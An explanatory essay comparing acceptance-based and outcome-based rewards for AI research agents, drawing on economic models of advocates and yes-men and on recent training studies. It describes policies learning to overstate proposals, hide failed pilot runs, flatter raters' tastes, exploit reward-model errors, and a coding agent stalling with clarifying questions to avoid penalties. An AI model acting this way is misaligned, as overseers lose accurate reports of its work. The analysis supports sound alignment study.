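# Rewarding AI researchers for accepted proposals or for verified results

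## What would an AI researcher be rewarded for, and when?

An AI researcher is a system, usually built around a large language model, that proposes research, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports on them. *rTaste* (2026), a test of such systems' judgment, notes that leading AI laboratories already credit agents with writing much of their code and supporting a fast-growing number of experiments. Developers improve these systems partly by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a high score more frequent, so someone has to decide what earns a high score.

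One option is an acceptance reward, given when overseers accept a proposal, regardless of the work's later results. A proposal is a request to commit resources to a project, a method or a change of direction, and an overseer is a person, or a model standing in for one, who approves or rejects it. The other option is an outcome reward, which depends on a verified result, meaning one that has been checked without relying on the researcher's own account of the work.

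### One project from proposal to check

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, that went through most of the relevant stages. Nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to let a weak model teach a stronger one. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model ends up only as good as its weak teacher and 1 if it reaches the best performance it is capable of.

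Each copy began by proposing its own ideas, and in this trial nobody had to approve them. In a laboratory with scarce computing power, an overseer would read each proposal and decide whether to fund it. An AI researcher rewarded for acceptance would receive its reward then, before anyone had run an experiment.

The agents then wrote code, trained models and sent their attempts to a remote server, which returned a score. They posted their findings to a shared forum. These posts are the agents' own accounts of their work, which makes them a poor basis for a reward. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a logged summary can differ from what ran, so a reward computed from the summary may credit work the agent never did.

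The outcome reward is based on checking the result. After five days, the best method scored 0.97 on the server, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers after seven days. Anthropic's staff then tried that method on kinds of task the agents had not worked on, where it recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. When they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, they found no statistically significant improvement.

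The verification lag is the time between a proposal and the verified result that determines its reward or penalty. It was short for the server's score, which came back while the agents were still working, and longer for the production trial. Anthropic used the score to guide the agents' search and did not train Claude on it, so the project shows where in the research process each reward would be given, but not how either would affect a model.

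### How a reward changes a model

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a set of probabilities over its possible outputs for a given request. The reward is a number assigned to an output. An update is a small change to the policy's weights that makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had a policy write eight research ideas for each request and compared each idea's reward with those of the others in its group. Suppose that overseers accept three of eight proposals, and that the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The average reward is 0.375. The usual formula subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, here about 0.48, which gives each accepted proposal a weight of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. The update makes the text of the accepted proposals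 more probable and the text of the rejected ones less probable. If the overseers accept all eight or none, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

This calculation uses only the number, so the update would be the same whether the overseers accepted those three proposals for their sound design or for their confident tone. In either case, it would act on the whole text of each proposal. The calculation is the same for an outcome reward, but the update has to wait for the results, and a rejected proposal that nobody carries out never has any.

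Overseers cannot read everything a policy writes during training, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the overseers' judgment and use its predictions as the reward. Gu and colleagues trained theirs on one researcher's ratings and needed no further judgments from that researcher while the policy learned. A reward model can also learn from results. *HARPA* (2025) used an automated agent to carry out proposals, recorded whether each outcome supported the hypothesis, contradicted it or left it open, and trained a scorer on those records. Like an overseer approving proposals, the scorer rates a proposal before the work is done, but its score predicts how the work will turn out.

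### What can count as a verified result

The most common check is a held-out test, a measurement on data that the researcher could not see or tune against. In *TasteVal* (2026), an evaluation of experimental judgment, every submission gets a validation score and a test score, but the researcher model is shown only the validation score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) did the same with agents that rewrite research agents. The agents worked towards a public score, but the system kept a rewrite only if it raised a grade on private data. In the main run, the system kept seven of 99 rewrites.

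Independent replication takes more effort, because someone else has to repeat the work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) trained agents to reproduce published findings. A judge model scored them with access to the original figure, their code and the full record of what they had done. That reward goes to the replicator, but a laboratory could use the same evidence to reward the researcher whose result held up.

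Later use can also verify a result, for example when a production model depends on it or other scientists build on it. *HindSight* (2026) scores generated ideas by matching them with papers that appeared in the 30 months after a cutoff date. Such a match is weaker evidence than a replication, because a field can take up a topic even if the particular idea is wrong.

The three checks can give different results for the same work. Anthropic's project would have earned nearly the full reward based on the server's score, about half based on the coding test, and nothing based on the production trial. Anthropic cautions that the production trial tested a single idea with a simple scoring method, so its failure is weak evidence against the approach. Even so, a developer who wants to reward verified results needs to specify which check determines the reward.

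### Research without an agreed check

Some research has no such check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a crisp quantitative measure improved, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. In "normal science", which for him includes biology, physics and mathematics, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts, or whether a proof is correct. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy and futurism, they can't rely on experiments or formal proof, and have to judge the work by thinking and arguing.

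Alignment research includes all of these kinds of work. The teaching problem in Anthropic's trial is number-go-up work. Anthropic chose it because it has a single objective measure of success, and says that most alignment problems are less neat. Much interpretability research, which examines the computations inside a model, is normal science. Carlsmith counts threat models, overall strategies, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) as conceptual work. He also includes early proposals that nobody could yet test, such as the 2018 suggestion that AI systems debate each other to help people judge their answers.

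Conceptual work offers few verifiable results on which to base an outcome reward. A developer could appoint a new, independent panel to judge the finished argument, which would be better than having no such panel. But the panel would still be giving an opinion about an argument, so the outcome reward would become an acceptance reward given later. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a poor record of judging such arguments, because disagreement in these fields is wide and persistent, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing work in their own field is good.

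How much this matters depends on how much conceptual work is needed. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a first automated alignment researcher, as good as the best human experts, mainly takes empirical research. He expects that getting all the way to a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, will also require conceptual advances. Ideas about debate and deceptive models started as theory and could be tested experimentally only as AI systems grew more capable. Some of the new advances may also become testable, but a training signal that depends on those tests could come years after the work.

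### From approval to result

Several groups have already trained research models on signals that lie between approval and result. Gu and colleagues used a researcher's own rating, which is the closest of these signals to approval. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) added some structure to the judgment by having a language model grade research plans against criteria specific to each problem. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a judge on citations, which show what a field went on to value, and then rewarded ideas that won the judge's comparisons. Executed experiments are the closest to the result. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an automated system implement each idea and based the reward on the measured performance.

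A reward signal based on past outcomes can be available before a new idea is tested. The citation judge learned from what happened after papers were published, but it scores a new idea before anyone has tried it. Si and colleagues had to run every experiment before they could assign its reward.

As of November 2026, no published study appears to have compared two versions of the same research agent, one with weights trained on acceptance and the other on verified results, though the literature is growing so fast that such a study may exist. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, released agents typically come without a re-runnable specification of the reward used to train them, so an outsider cannot trace a difference in their behaviour to a difference in reward.

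Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, come closest. They asked Claude and GPT models for claims about the design of small neural networks, of the form "this change helps more when that other part is set a certain way". Published tables list the measured performance of every design in question, so looking up the results shows whether a claim is true. Over several rounds, an optimiser model rewrote the claim-writing model's instructions and workflow, keeping what scored best. The score was a judge model's rating of novelty and quality in one version of the experiment, and the number of true claims in another.

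The version selected for the judge's score raised that score but cut the share of true claims by 46 to 68 percent, depending on the model and the benchmark. With Claude Opus on one benchmark, the share fell from 87 to 28 percent. Part of the reason is that the optimiser's instructions banned two types of claim "because experts find them obvious", and those were the types most often true. Yang and Shi report that the version selected for true claims kept to safe ones. Compared with a plain request, neither version found more true claims that other models doubted.

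This is suggestive but weak evidence that the choice of signal matters. The judge-selected version came from a single run of the optimiser. The procedure changed the prompts and workflow but not the model's weights. The judge rated lists of claims without committing resources to them, and the tables showed immediately which claims were true, so the experiment had no verification lag.

### Two proposals

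An invented example helps quantify the difference between the rewards. An AI researcher can submit either of two proposals. Proposal A has a 60 percent chance of succeeding if carried out, but it looks dull, and overseers accept it 40 percent of the time. Proposal B has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, but it looks appealing, and overseers accept it 70 percent of the time. A proposal succeeds if its result passes a threshold set before the work begins, as in *rTaste*, where agents forecast whether their own experiments will meet a registered threshold.

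The figures are made up, but researchers have reported a similar pattern. Si and colleagues write that in their earlier studies with expert reviewers, ideas from language models often looked convincing but turned out to be ineffective when human researchers carried them out.

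## Why would rewarding acceptance encourage advocacy?

Suppose an accepted proposal earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. In the invented example, proposal B then earns 0.7 on average and proposal A earns 0.4, although A is three times as likely to succeed. If the policy submits B with probability b and A otherwise, its expected reward is 0.4 + 0.3b. This reward increases with b, so training shifts the policy towards B until it hardly ever proposes A.

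The formula doesn't include the chances of success, 60 and 20 percent. If the AI researcher redesigned B and doubled its chance of success, but overseers didn't notice the improvement, the expected reward for B would still be 0.7. If the researcher instead rewrote B's summary and raised the chance of acceptance to 0.8, the expected reward would rise by 0.1, even if B had no chance of succeeding. Advocacy pressure is this gain in expected reward from making acceptance more likely without making the proposal better.

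### Three ways to raise the chance of acceptance

An AI researcher can get more proposals accepted by improving the project, arguing for it more persuasively, or picking a project that fits what overseers already believe. A developer who rewards acceptance hopes for better projects, and competent overseers will often recognise them. But an increase in acceptance earns the same reward however the researcher achieves it, so training favours the changes that most influence overseers and that the policy most readily produces. This can favour advocacy, because a confident summary is easy to write and every overseer reads it, while a better control condition may take a lot of thought and fill only one line of the proposal.

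Some persuasion is useful, because a clear explanation helps overseers see why a good project is good and may expose the weakness of a bad one. Persuasion is a problem when it works equally well for good and bad projects.

Economists have studied these incentives in people for decades, mostly in models of experts who gather information for someone else's decision.

### Paying for decisions instead of information

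*Advocates*, by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), presents the best-known model of advocacy. A decision maker hires agents to look for arguments for and against a policy. Paying them for each useful piece of evidence is difficult because it is hard to specify in advance what will count as useful, and hard to prove to a third party afterwards that an agent delivered it. A decision is much easier to verify, so the decision maker pays the agents according to the decision. Lawyers who take a share of the damages are paid in a similar way, since they earn more for winning, whatever the quality of their evidence.

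In the model, the decision maker has three options, for example expanding nuclear power, expanding coal power or keeping the status quo. Searching for evidence in favour of one fuel takes an agent effort K and succeeds with probability x. The decision maker expands a fuel if evidence turns up for that fuel alone, and keeps the status quo if it turns up for both or neither.

Let x be one half and K be 1, and suppose a single agent receives 4 whenever the decision moves away from the status quo. An agent who searches on one side finds evidence half the time and expects to gain 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. An agent who searches on both sides changes the decision only if exactly one search succeeds. That also happens half the time, but two searches cost 2, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 0. The second search is as likely to cancel the first as to make up for its failure, so the agent does better to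 search on only one side.

A larger payment wouldn't help when x is one half or more. If the agent receives w for either change, the second search adds x(1 − 2x)w − K to the expected gain, which is then negative however large w is. The same holds if the decision maker sets different payments for the three decisions. When x is smaller, a high enough payment produces both searches, but the expected payment exceeds their cost. With x at one quarter, the agent has to receive 8K for either change, an average of 3K for two searches that cost 2K.

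Hiring two opposed advocates solves this problem. One receives 4 if nuclear power wins and nothing otherwise, and the other receives 4 if coal wins. If x is again one half and both search, each expects to win a quarter of the time and so to receive 1, just enough to cover the effort. An advocate who doesn't search can't win. The decision maker gets evidence on both sides and, on average, pays no more than the searches cost.

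All this assumes that the evidence reaches the decision maker. A single agent who finds evidence on both sides and can hide it will present one piece and suppress the other. An advocate who finds evidence against their own cause will hide it, so the status quo may survive only because one side hid its evidence and the other found none.

An AI researcher rewarded for acceptance resembles one of these advocates, but has no opponent. It is rewarded when its proposal to change the status quo is accepted, and evidence against the proposal can only make that less likely. A developer could provide an opponent by training a second model as a critic and rewarding it for well-founded rejections.

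Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, give a reason for letting the critic go second. In their two-period extension of the model, if both advocates search from the start and one finds evidence early, the other can at best restore the status quo. The decision maker therefore has to pay for the status quo as well, so agents are sometimes paid for doing nothing. When the advocates take turns, the second one's payment can depend on what the first one found. Government budgets often follow this order, with spending ministries making their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Taking turns makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

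Opposition may not help, though. In Dur's model of political advisers who can manipulate information, competition makes the advisers less willing to produce information.

### Fitting what overseers already believe

An expert can also win approval by telling the decision maker what they already think. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how this can happen even when an employer wants honest work and sets up incentives to get it.

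Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model in plain terms. A boss needs to know some number, such as the best setting for part of a design. A worker can estimate it, and more effort makes the estimate more accurate. The boss also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only compare the worker's estimate with their own, and so rewards the worker for coming close to it.

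This works as long as the worker knows nothing about the boss's view. Both estimates centre on the truth, so the worker's best guess at the boss's estimate is an honest guess at the truth. Once the worker can find out the boss's view, copying it earns a larger reward. Suppose the worker's estimate is typically off by 1 and the boss's by 2, with independent errors. An honest report will typically differ from the boss's estimate by about 2.2, whereas a copy will match it exactly and earn the full reward. The boss could have combined an honest report with their own estimate to reduce the typical error to about 0.9. With the copy, the error stays at 2, and the boss may become more confident for no good reason.

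In Prendergast's model, workers want to conform because the firm needs to motivate effort. Stronger incentives to work also strengthen the incentive to agree, so a firm may do best to drop incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest.

Overcoming Bias objects that a boss in this model should hide their opinion until the last moment, while real bosses with yes-men tend to make their opinions plain. It suggests this is because these bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. The objection is about offices, but hiding one's opinion is also relevant to AI training. Shen (2025), in *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information*, studies a decision maker who has private information and hires an agent to carry out the agent's own recommendation. The decision maker does best by approaching agents one at a time, telling them nothing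 about what came before, and hiring as soon as possible.

Overseers would struggle to hide what they favour from a policy in training. They could leave their opinions out of the instructions, but every acceptance or rejection reveals something about them. Over thousands of proposals, the updates would build those preferences into the policy's weights.

Caring about a project's quality doesn't fully protect an adviser from this pressure. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the adviser values each project exactly as the decision maker does. They disagree only about doing nothing, which has value only to the decision maker. In one example, a risky project is worth either 1 or 7 and a steady one either 4 or 6, with all values equally likely. Only the adviser knows the actual values.

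Suppose that doing nothing is worth 5.25 to the decision maker. An honest adviser would recommend the risky project only when it was worth 7, and the decision maker would accept. When the risky project was worth 1, the adviser would recommend the steady one, but the decision maker would turn it down because it would then be worth only 5 on average. The honest adviser would therefore get nothing half the time.

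The model has another equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that neither side would gain by changing alone. The decision maker always accepts the risky project when it is recommended, but accepts the steady one only a quarter of the time. When the risky project is worth 1 and the steady one 4, the adviser still recommends the risky one 40 percent of the time, although both parties would prefer the steady one. The adviser favours the risky project, despite its lower average value (4 against 5), because a recommendation makes it look better. Che and colleagues find that some of this pandering remains even if the decision maker can commit in advance to the best rule for responding to recommendations.

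That adviser at least gains more from a better project. A flat acceptance reward gives an AI researcher 1 whether the project is worth 4 or 7.

### When rewarding decisions makes sense

Rewarding results is also difficult because they may be uncertain or arrive years later. *Motivating Agents to Acquire Information* (2017) starts from this problem and proposes using advisers' desire to influence the decision as an incentive. In its model, a decision maker and two advisers all care about the consequences, and payments aren't possible. Each adviser can produce information of low or high accuracy, and the decision maker sees the information but can't be sure how accurate it is. The best rule makes the final decision "exceedingly sensitive" to what the advisers jointly provide, which gives them more reason to produce accurate information.

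In related models, an adviser's wish to win can also be useful. *Partisan Advocates* concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. In *Opinions as incentives* (2007), advisers share the decision maker's goals but start with different beliefs. Those who disagree more have a stronger incentive to gather information, partly to persuade, but they reveal less of what they find. The decision maker still does best to choose an adviser who disagrees at least a little.

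This is a serious argument for acceptance rewards in research that takes years to verify, but it depends on overseers responding to evidence. Suppose the overseers in the worked example instead ignore how appealing a proposal looks and accept it only if a small pilot experiment comes out positive. The pilot is positive for 80 percent of projects that would succeed and 20 percent of those that would fail. Overseers then accept A 56 percent of the time and B 32 percent of the time. Rewarding acceptance now favours A, the better project, and encourages the AI researcher to run pilots.

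The chances of acceptance change again if the AI researcher can repeat the pilot and report only the best run. With three independent runs, B's chance rises from 32 to 59 percent, above A's chance with one honest run. Repeating A's pilot would raise its chance to 79 percent, so A would still be more likely to be accepted. But the overseers would fund B most of the time, and the reward would train the policy to hide failed pilots. They could prevent this by running the pilots themselves or by requiring a complete log.

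Repeated dealings can also restrain a biased adviser. *A Theory of Advocates* describes a planner who consults the same advocate on a series of important decisions and learns each time how accurate the advice was. An advocate who wants to keep their influence has less reason to distort their advice. This restraint is weakest when results are slow to arrive, because the planner learns little about the advocate's accuracy in the meantime. The argument for rewarding decisions is also strongest in those cases.

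### From economic agents to trained policies

The agents in most of these models know how they will be paid, dislike effort and choose whatever benefits them most. A trained policy may have none of these traits. If it overstates the case for some of its proposals, and overseers accept those more often, rewarding acceptance makes overstatement more likely. This can happen even if the policy doesn't want acceptance, intend to mislead anyone or know that overseers exist.

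Training can reinforce only what the policy samples, so the policy must first produce some persuasive proposals by chance. A language model is likely to do so because it has learned from large amounts of human writing, much of which argues for something. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes this penalty in its standard training loop. The penalty limits how far training can push a policy towards advocacy, but it also limits improvements in the research.

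Dewatripont and Tirole's argument about one-sided search holds even if the agent does not dislike effort. If K is zero and x is more than one half, a second search still lowers the single agent's expected payment, because it is more likely to cancel the first than to replace it. When an AI researcher is rewarded for acceptance, reporting a serious flaw lowers the expected reward whatever the value of x, as long as overseers take the flaw seriously.

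Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, point out that Dewatripont and Tirole allow the decision maker to commit to payments in advance. This assumption fits AI training better than most workplaces, because a developer writes the reward into the training code, while an employer may go back on a promised bonus. Beniers and colleagues' assumption that agents can neither forge nor conceal evidence fits less well, because a language model can describe an experiment it never ran or leave out one that failed.

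The defence of decision-based reward carries over least well to AI models because it relies on advisers who care about the consequences of the decision. An acceptance reward doesn't create that concern, so it would have to come from the rest of the model's training.

### Penalising rejection

A developer might try to discourage weak proposals by penalising rejection. If the reward is 1 for acceptance, −1 for rejection and 0 for submitting nothing, proposal B now has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while A has 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The AI researcher learns to submit B and withhold A, so the overseers never see the project with the 60 percent chance of success.

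More generally, if the reward is r for acceptance and −c for rejection, and overseers accept with probability p, the expected reward is (r + c)p − c. Submitting beats silence when p is greater than c/(r + c). This condition depends on the chance of acceptance, not the chance of success. Changing r and c moves the threshold but never makes A's expected reward higher than B's. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) illustrates the training of a code-suggestion model with rewards of 0.75 for acceptance and −0.25 for rejection. These values set the threshold at 25 percent, and both proposals' chances of acceptance exceed it.

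A penalty for rejection can also increase the pressure to advocate. If acceptance earns a reward r and rejection brings a penalty c, raising the chance of acceptance by 0.1 raises the expected reward by 0.1 × (r + c). When r and c are both 1, the gain is 0.2, twice what it would be without the penalty, because a more persuasive case makes the reward more likely and the penalty less likely.

Penalizing rejected proposals saves overseers' time, and it does little harm if they mostly accept the projects that would succeed. It does the most harm with unconventional proposals, which overseers may misjudge and reject. Overseers can reconsider a rejected proposal, or fund a few at random to find out how often they were wrong, but they can't do either with a proposal that the AI researcher never submitted.

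Developers have seen a model learn to hold back in this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training a coding agent on real users' responses in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Part of the reward was based on the edits the agent made. The agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. The developers noticed because they were monitoring that rate, and they adjusted the reward. A laboratory could monitor the number of proposals in the same way, but that number could stay steady even as the proposals shifted from projects like A to projects like B.

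## What have experiments found when models are trained on approval?

If overseers could predict results from proposals, rewarding accepted proposals would train much the same policy as rewarding verified results. The more approval and results differ, the more room a model has to earn reward through advocacy. Several groups have measured this difference without training a model on approval, and their findings help interpret the training experiments.

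### How ideas fared once researchers tried them

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared reviewers' opinions of research ideas before and after someone carried them out. The earlier opinions came from a previous study, in which reviewers scored the written proposals. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote 24. All proposed new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, coding and factual accuracy.

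Si and colleagues assigned each of 43 researchers a random idea on one of the topics that researcher had chosen, without revealing whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each handed in code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects.

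| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores. The human ideas finished ahead on every score, but that lead is less certain, because chance could explain it when each idea counts once. A reward based on the early effectiveness scores would have favoured the model's ideas by 1.2 points, while one based on the later scores would have favoured the human ideas by 0.7.

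The early scores would be little help to an overseer choosing among one AI researcher's proposals, because in most cases they correlated only weakly with the later scores. For the model's ideas, early and later excitement scores were moderately negatively correlated.

This was partly because the early reviewers often assumed the method would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results and also noticed problems that the early reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons and high computing costs.

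One of the model's proposals promised that native speakers and cultural experts would rate the outputs, which an early reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six of the model's ideas, but none of the human ideas, lost a planned human evaluation in this way. Promises like these make a proposal more appealing, and whoever writes it doesn't have to carry them out. They explain little of the gap, though, since the main findings held when Si and colleagues removed those six ideas.

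The gap appeared even though nobody had trained this agent to get research ideas accepted, and rewarding acceptance might widen it. The study is limited as evidence about results because its final scores are reviewers' opinions of finished work, although these reviewers could see the code and measurements. Prompting methods are also easy to try, and newer models may be better at judging what is feasible.

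In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues judged research ideas by measured performance instead of opinions. They took pairs of ideas with the same goal from published papers, such as two methods of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. On pairs from natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, 25 experts chose correctly 48.9 percent of the time, about the same as random guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen's team had trained on about 6,000 other pairs and given a paper search tool chose correctly 64.4 percent of the time.

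This test is harder than most funding decisions because both ideas in a pair were good enough to publish. Overseers can probably reject hopeless proposals more reliably than these experts picked the better idea. But a capable AI researcher would submit few hopeless proposals, so its overseers would mostly choose among plausible ones. The trained predictor also did better than OpenAI's o3, which did no better than chance even with the same search tool. The predictor's advantage came largely from learning from past results, which play no part in a reward for acceptance.

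### How often experts agree about a proposal

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton studied the kind of judgment that an acceptance reward would rely on in AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

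Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's 53 percent of the time. Agreement with colleagues who had not taken part in the discussion rose to 68 percent for preferences that researchers had revised after discussion and held with strong confidence. The increase required both discussion and strong confidence. Across all confidence levels, agreement after discussion was 49 percent. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion involved strong confidence, so most judgments a laboratory collected this way would not reach 68 percent agreement.

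The researchers may have judged better than chance despite their low agreement. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability a, making errors independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 53 percent when a is about 62 percent. However, researchers may share a mistaken belief, which raises their agreement without making them more accurate. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark can't distinguish these cases.

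The recorded discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one was unaware of relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such errors. In 23 percent they made different factual predictions, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21 percent they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently. Experiments could settle many of the factual disagreements, but a reward for acceptance is given before the experiments are run.

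Noise in overseers' judgments is distinct from advocacy pressure, but it affects how much a model gains from advocacy. Suppose, using invented figures, that a better experimental design raises the chance of acceptance from 50 to 52 percent, because overseers often misjudge designs, while a more confident summary raises it from 50 to 60 percent. Random errors average out over thousands of proposals, leaving a reward for the summary five times as large as the reward for the design. Collecting more ratings would make the estimates of both effects more precise but wouldn't change that ratio. Discussion and confidence filtering could change it if they make overseers more sensitive to the design.

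Replacing the researchers with a model would add different errors. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which one researcher had a clear and confident preference, and estimated that other experts would agree with 77 percent of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent, and the others did no better than chance. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were given the researchers' rubric, which included an instruction not to focus on this. A policy trained on such a judge could get more reward by echoing the wording of the request.

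### Training on one researcher's taste

Gu and colleagues ran TIGER, their system for learning a researcher's taste, separately for five raters: two PhD researchers and three language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each rated 2,000 ideas. For each rater, they trained a reward model on the ratings, then trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write ideas that the reward model scored highly.

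Gu and colleagues expected polished descriptions and unsupported claims to get high scores, so they took two precautions. First, before the reward model scored an idea, another model rewrote it in plain language, removing promotional words and unjustified certainty. The update applied to the policy's original text, but because the reward model saw only the rewrite, promotional wording should not have raised the score by itself. Second, a language model judging quality subtracted up to one point for each of five faults: misrepresenting the literature or presenting hopes as findings, repeating earlier work, being infeasible, being unimportant, and being incoherent.

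On a scale from 0 to 7, training raised the reward model's average score by 0.57 for Terra's policy (to 4.57), 1.13 for Haiku's (to 4.77) and 1.10 for Gemini's (to 4.85). Training aims to raise this score, and the increases could come from better ideas, a closer fit to the rater, or errors in the reward model. To check them, Gu and colleagues asked the original raters to choose between ideas from the trained policy and ideas from GPT-4.1, without telling them which was which.

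Gemini chose the trained policy's ideas in 52 of 76 pairs, Terra in 46 and Haiku in 43. The two PhD researchers chose them in 19 and 17 of 30 pairs. Only Gemini's result is clearly beyond chance. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the first researcher's about one time in five, and as the second's more than half the time. An 8-billion-parameter model that performs about as well as GPT-4.1 may still be useful. But the experiment doesn't establish that training on predicted approval increased human raters' approval, particularly since the raters did not compare the trained policy with the untrained one.

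Terra chose the trained policy's ideas over those of the original Qwen3-8B in 60 of 76 pairs. Gu and colleagues also trained versions of Terra's policy, each missing one component, and had Terra compare each with the full system.

| Component removed | Pairs won by the full system | Pairs won by the reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 | 7 |
| Reward model | 51 | 25 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 | 31 |

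The version without the quality judge was trained to maximize Terra's predicted approval, with only format and length limits, and Terra disliked the result. The version without the reward model, which had never been trained on Terra's taste, did better against the full system. This fits a known problem in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors and loses the approval that the reward model was supposed to predict. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the quality judge may have added useful information, and Gu and colleagues did not directly compare the version without the judge with the untrained model.

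It is unclear whether neutral rewriting helped, because chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 45 to 31 about one time in seven. Two features of the experiment could also have kept the difference small even if persuasive wording is a serious problem. Every version of the policy had instructions to use "plain, restrained language", which left less for the rewriter to remove. The comparison also measured which ideas Terra preferred, and a judge swayed by confident wording would count that wording as an improvement. A more informative test would have dropped the instruction and measured how the wording changed during training.

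Another comparison is relevant to the yes-man problem, in which an adviser learns what the decision maker already believes. Terra, Gemini and Haiku each judged ideas from the policy trained on their own ratings against ideas from the policies trained for the other two, after all the ideas were rewritten to remove promotional language. In all six comparisons, the judge preferred the policy trained on its own ratings, which won between 63 and 97 percent of the pairs. Training that only improved qualities every judge values would not explain this pattern, so the policies had learned something particular to each rater beyond promotional language.

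Gu and colleagues wanted this result because they aimed to serve individual researchers. It would be a drawback for a laboratory that wants to find out which projects work, unless the rater's taste predicts that. Tastes differed widely between people and models. The reward model trained on the second PhD researcher's ratings ordered 80 percent of that person's pairs correctly, while the one trained on Haiku's ratings ordered only 46 percent of them correctly. A developer who used Haiku as a stand-in for that researcher would be rewarding preferences the researcher doesn't hold.

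Nobody carried out any of TIGER's ideas, so it isn't known whether the training made them more or less likely to succeed. Finding out would require carrying out ideas from before and after training and checking whether their success rose along with their scores. That could take a lot of work, since the 43 projects in the study by Si and colleagues took about 4,400 hours.

### Rewarding rubrics and rebuttals

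*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* reports a stronger human preference for the trained model's plans. A language model extracted research goals from published papers, along with a rubric for each goal listing the features a good plan should have. Qwen3-30B-A3B was then trained to write plans, which a fixed copy of the same model graded against the rubrics. Machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours on the evaluation, preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70 percent of the goals. They also approved 84 percent of the rubric items.

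A specific rubric probably rewards persuasive writing less than an overall rating does, because a confident tone doesn't supply a missing control experiment. But a grader may give credit for a plan that mentions a control without describing one that would work. The 70 percent figure is again a preference between plans that nobody carried out, and the experts in Si and colleagues' study had also preferred the model's ideas before they were carried out. Training with the rubric made plans more attractive to experts and may have made them better, but the experiment can't show how much of that preference would remain once the plans were carried out.

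Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, trained another system, InternAdvocate, to write rebuttals, the replies that authors send to reviewers who have criticised their papers. The largest part of the reward measured how closely a rebuttal resembled the one the human authors had written. The rest depended on the format, on moderate use of a literature search tool, and on citations, with a penalty for any reference that the search had not returned. The experiment was not a direct test of training for acceptance, because the reward did not depend on whether the reviewer raised the paper's score.

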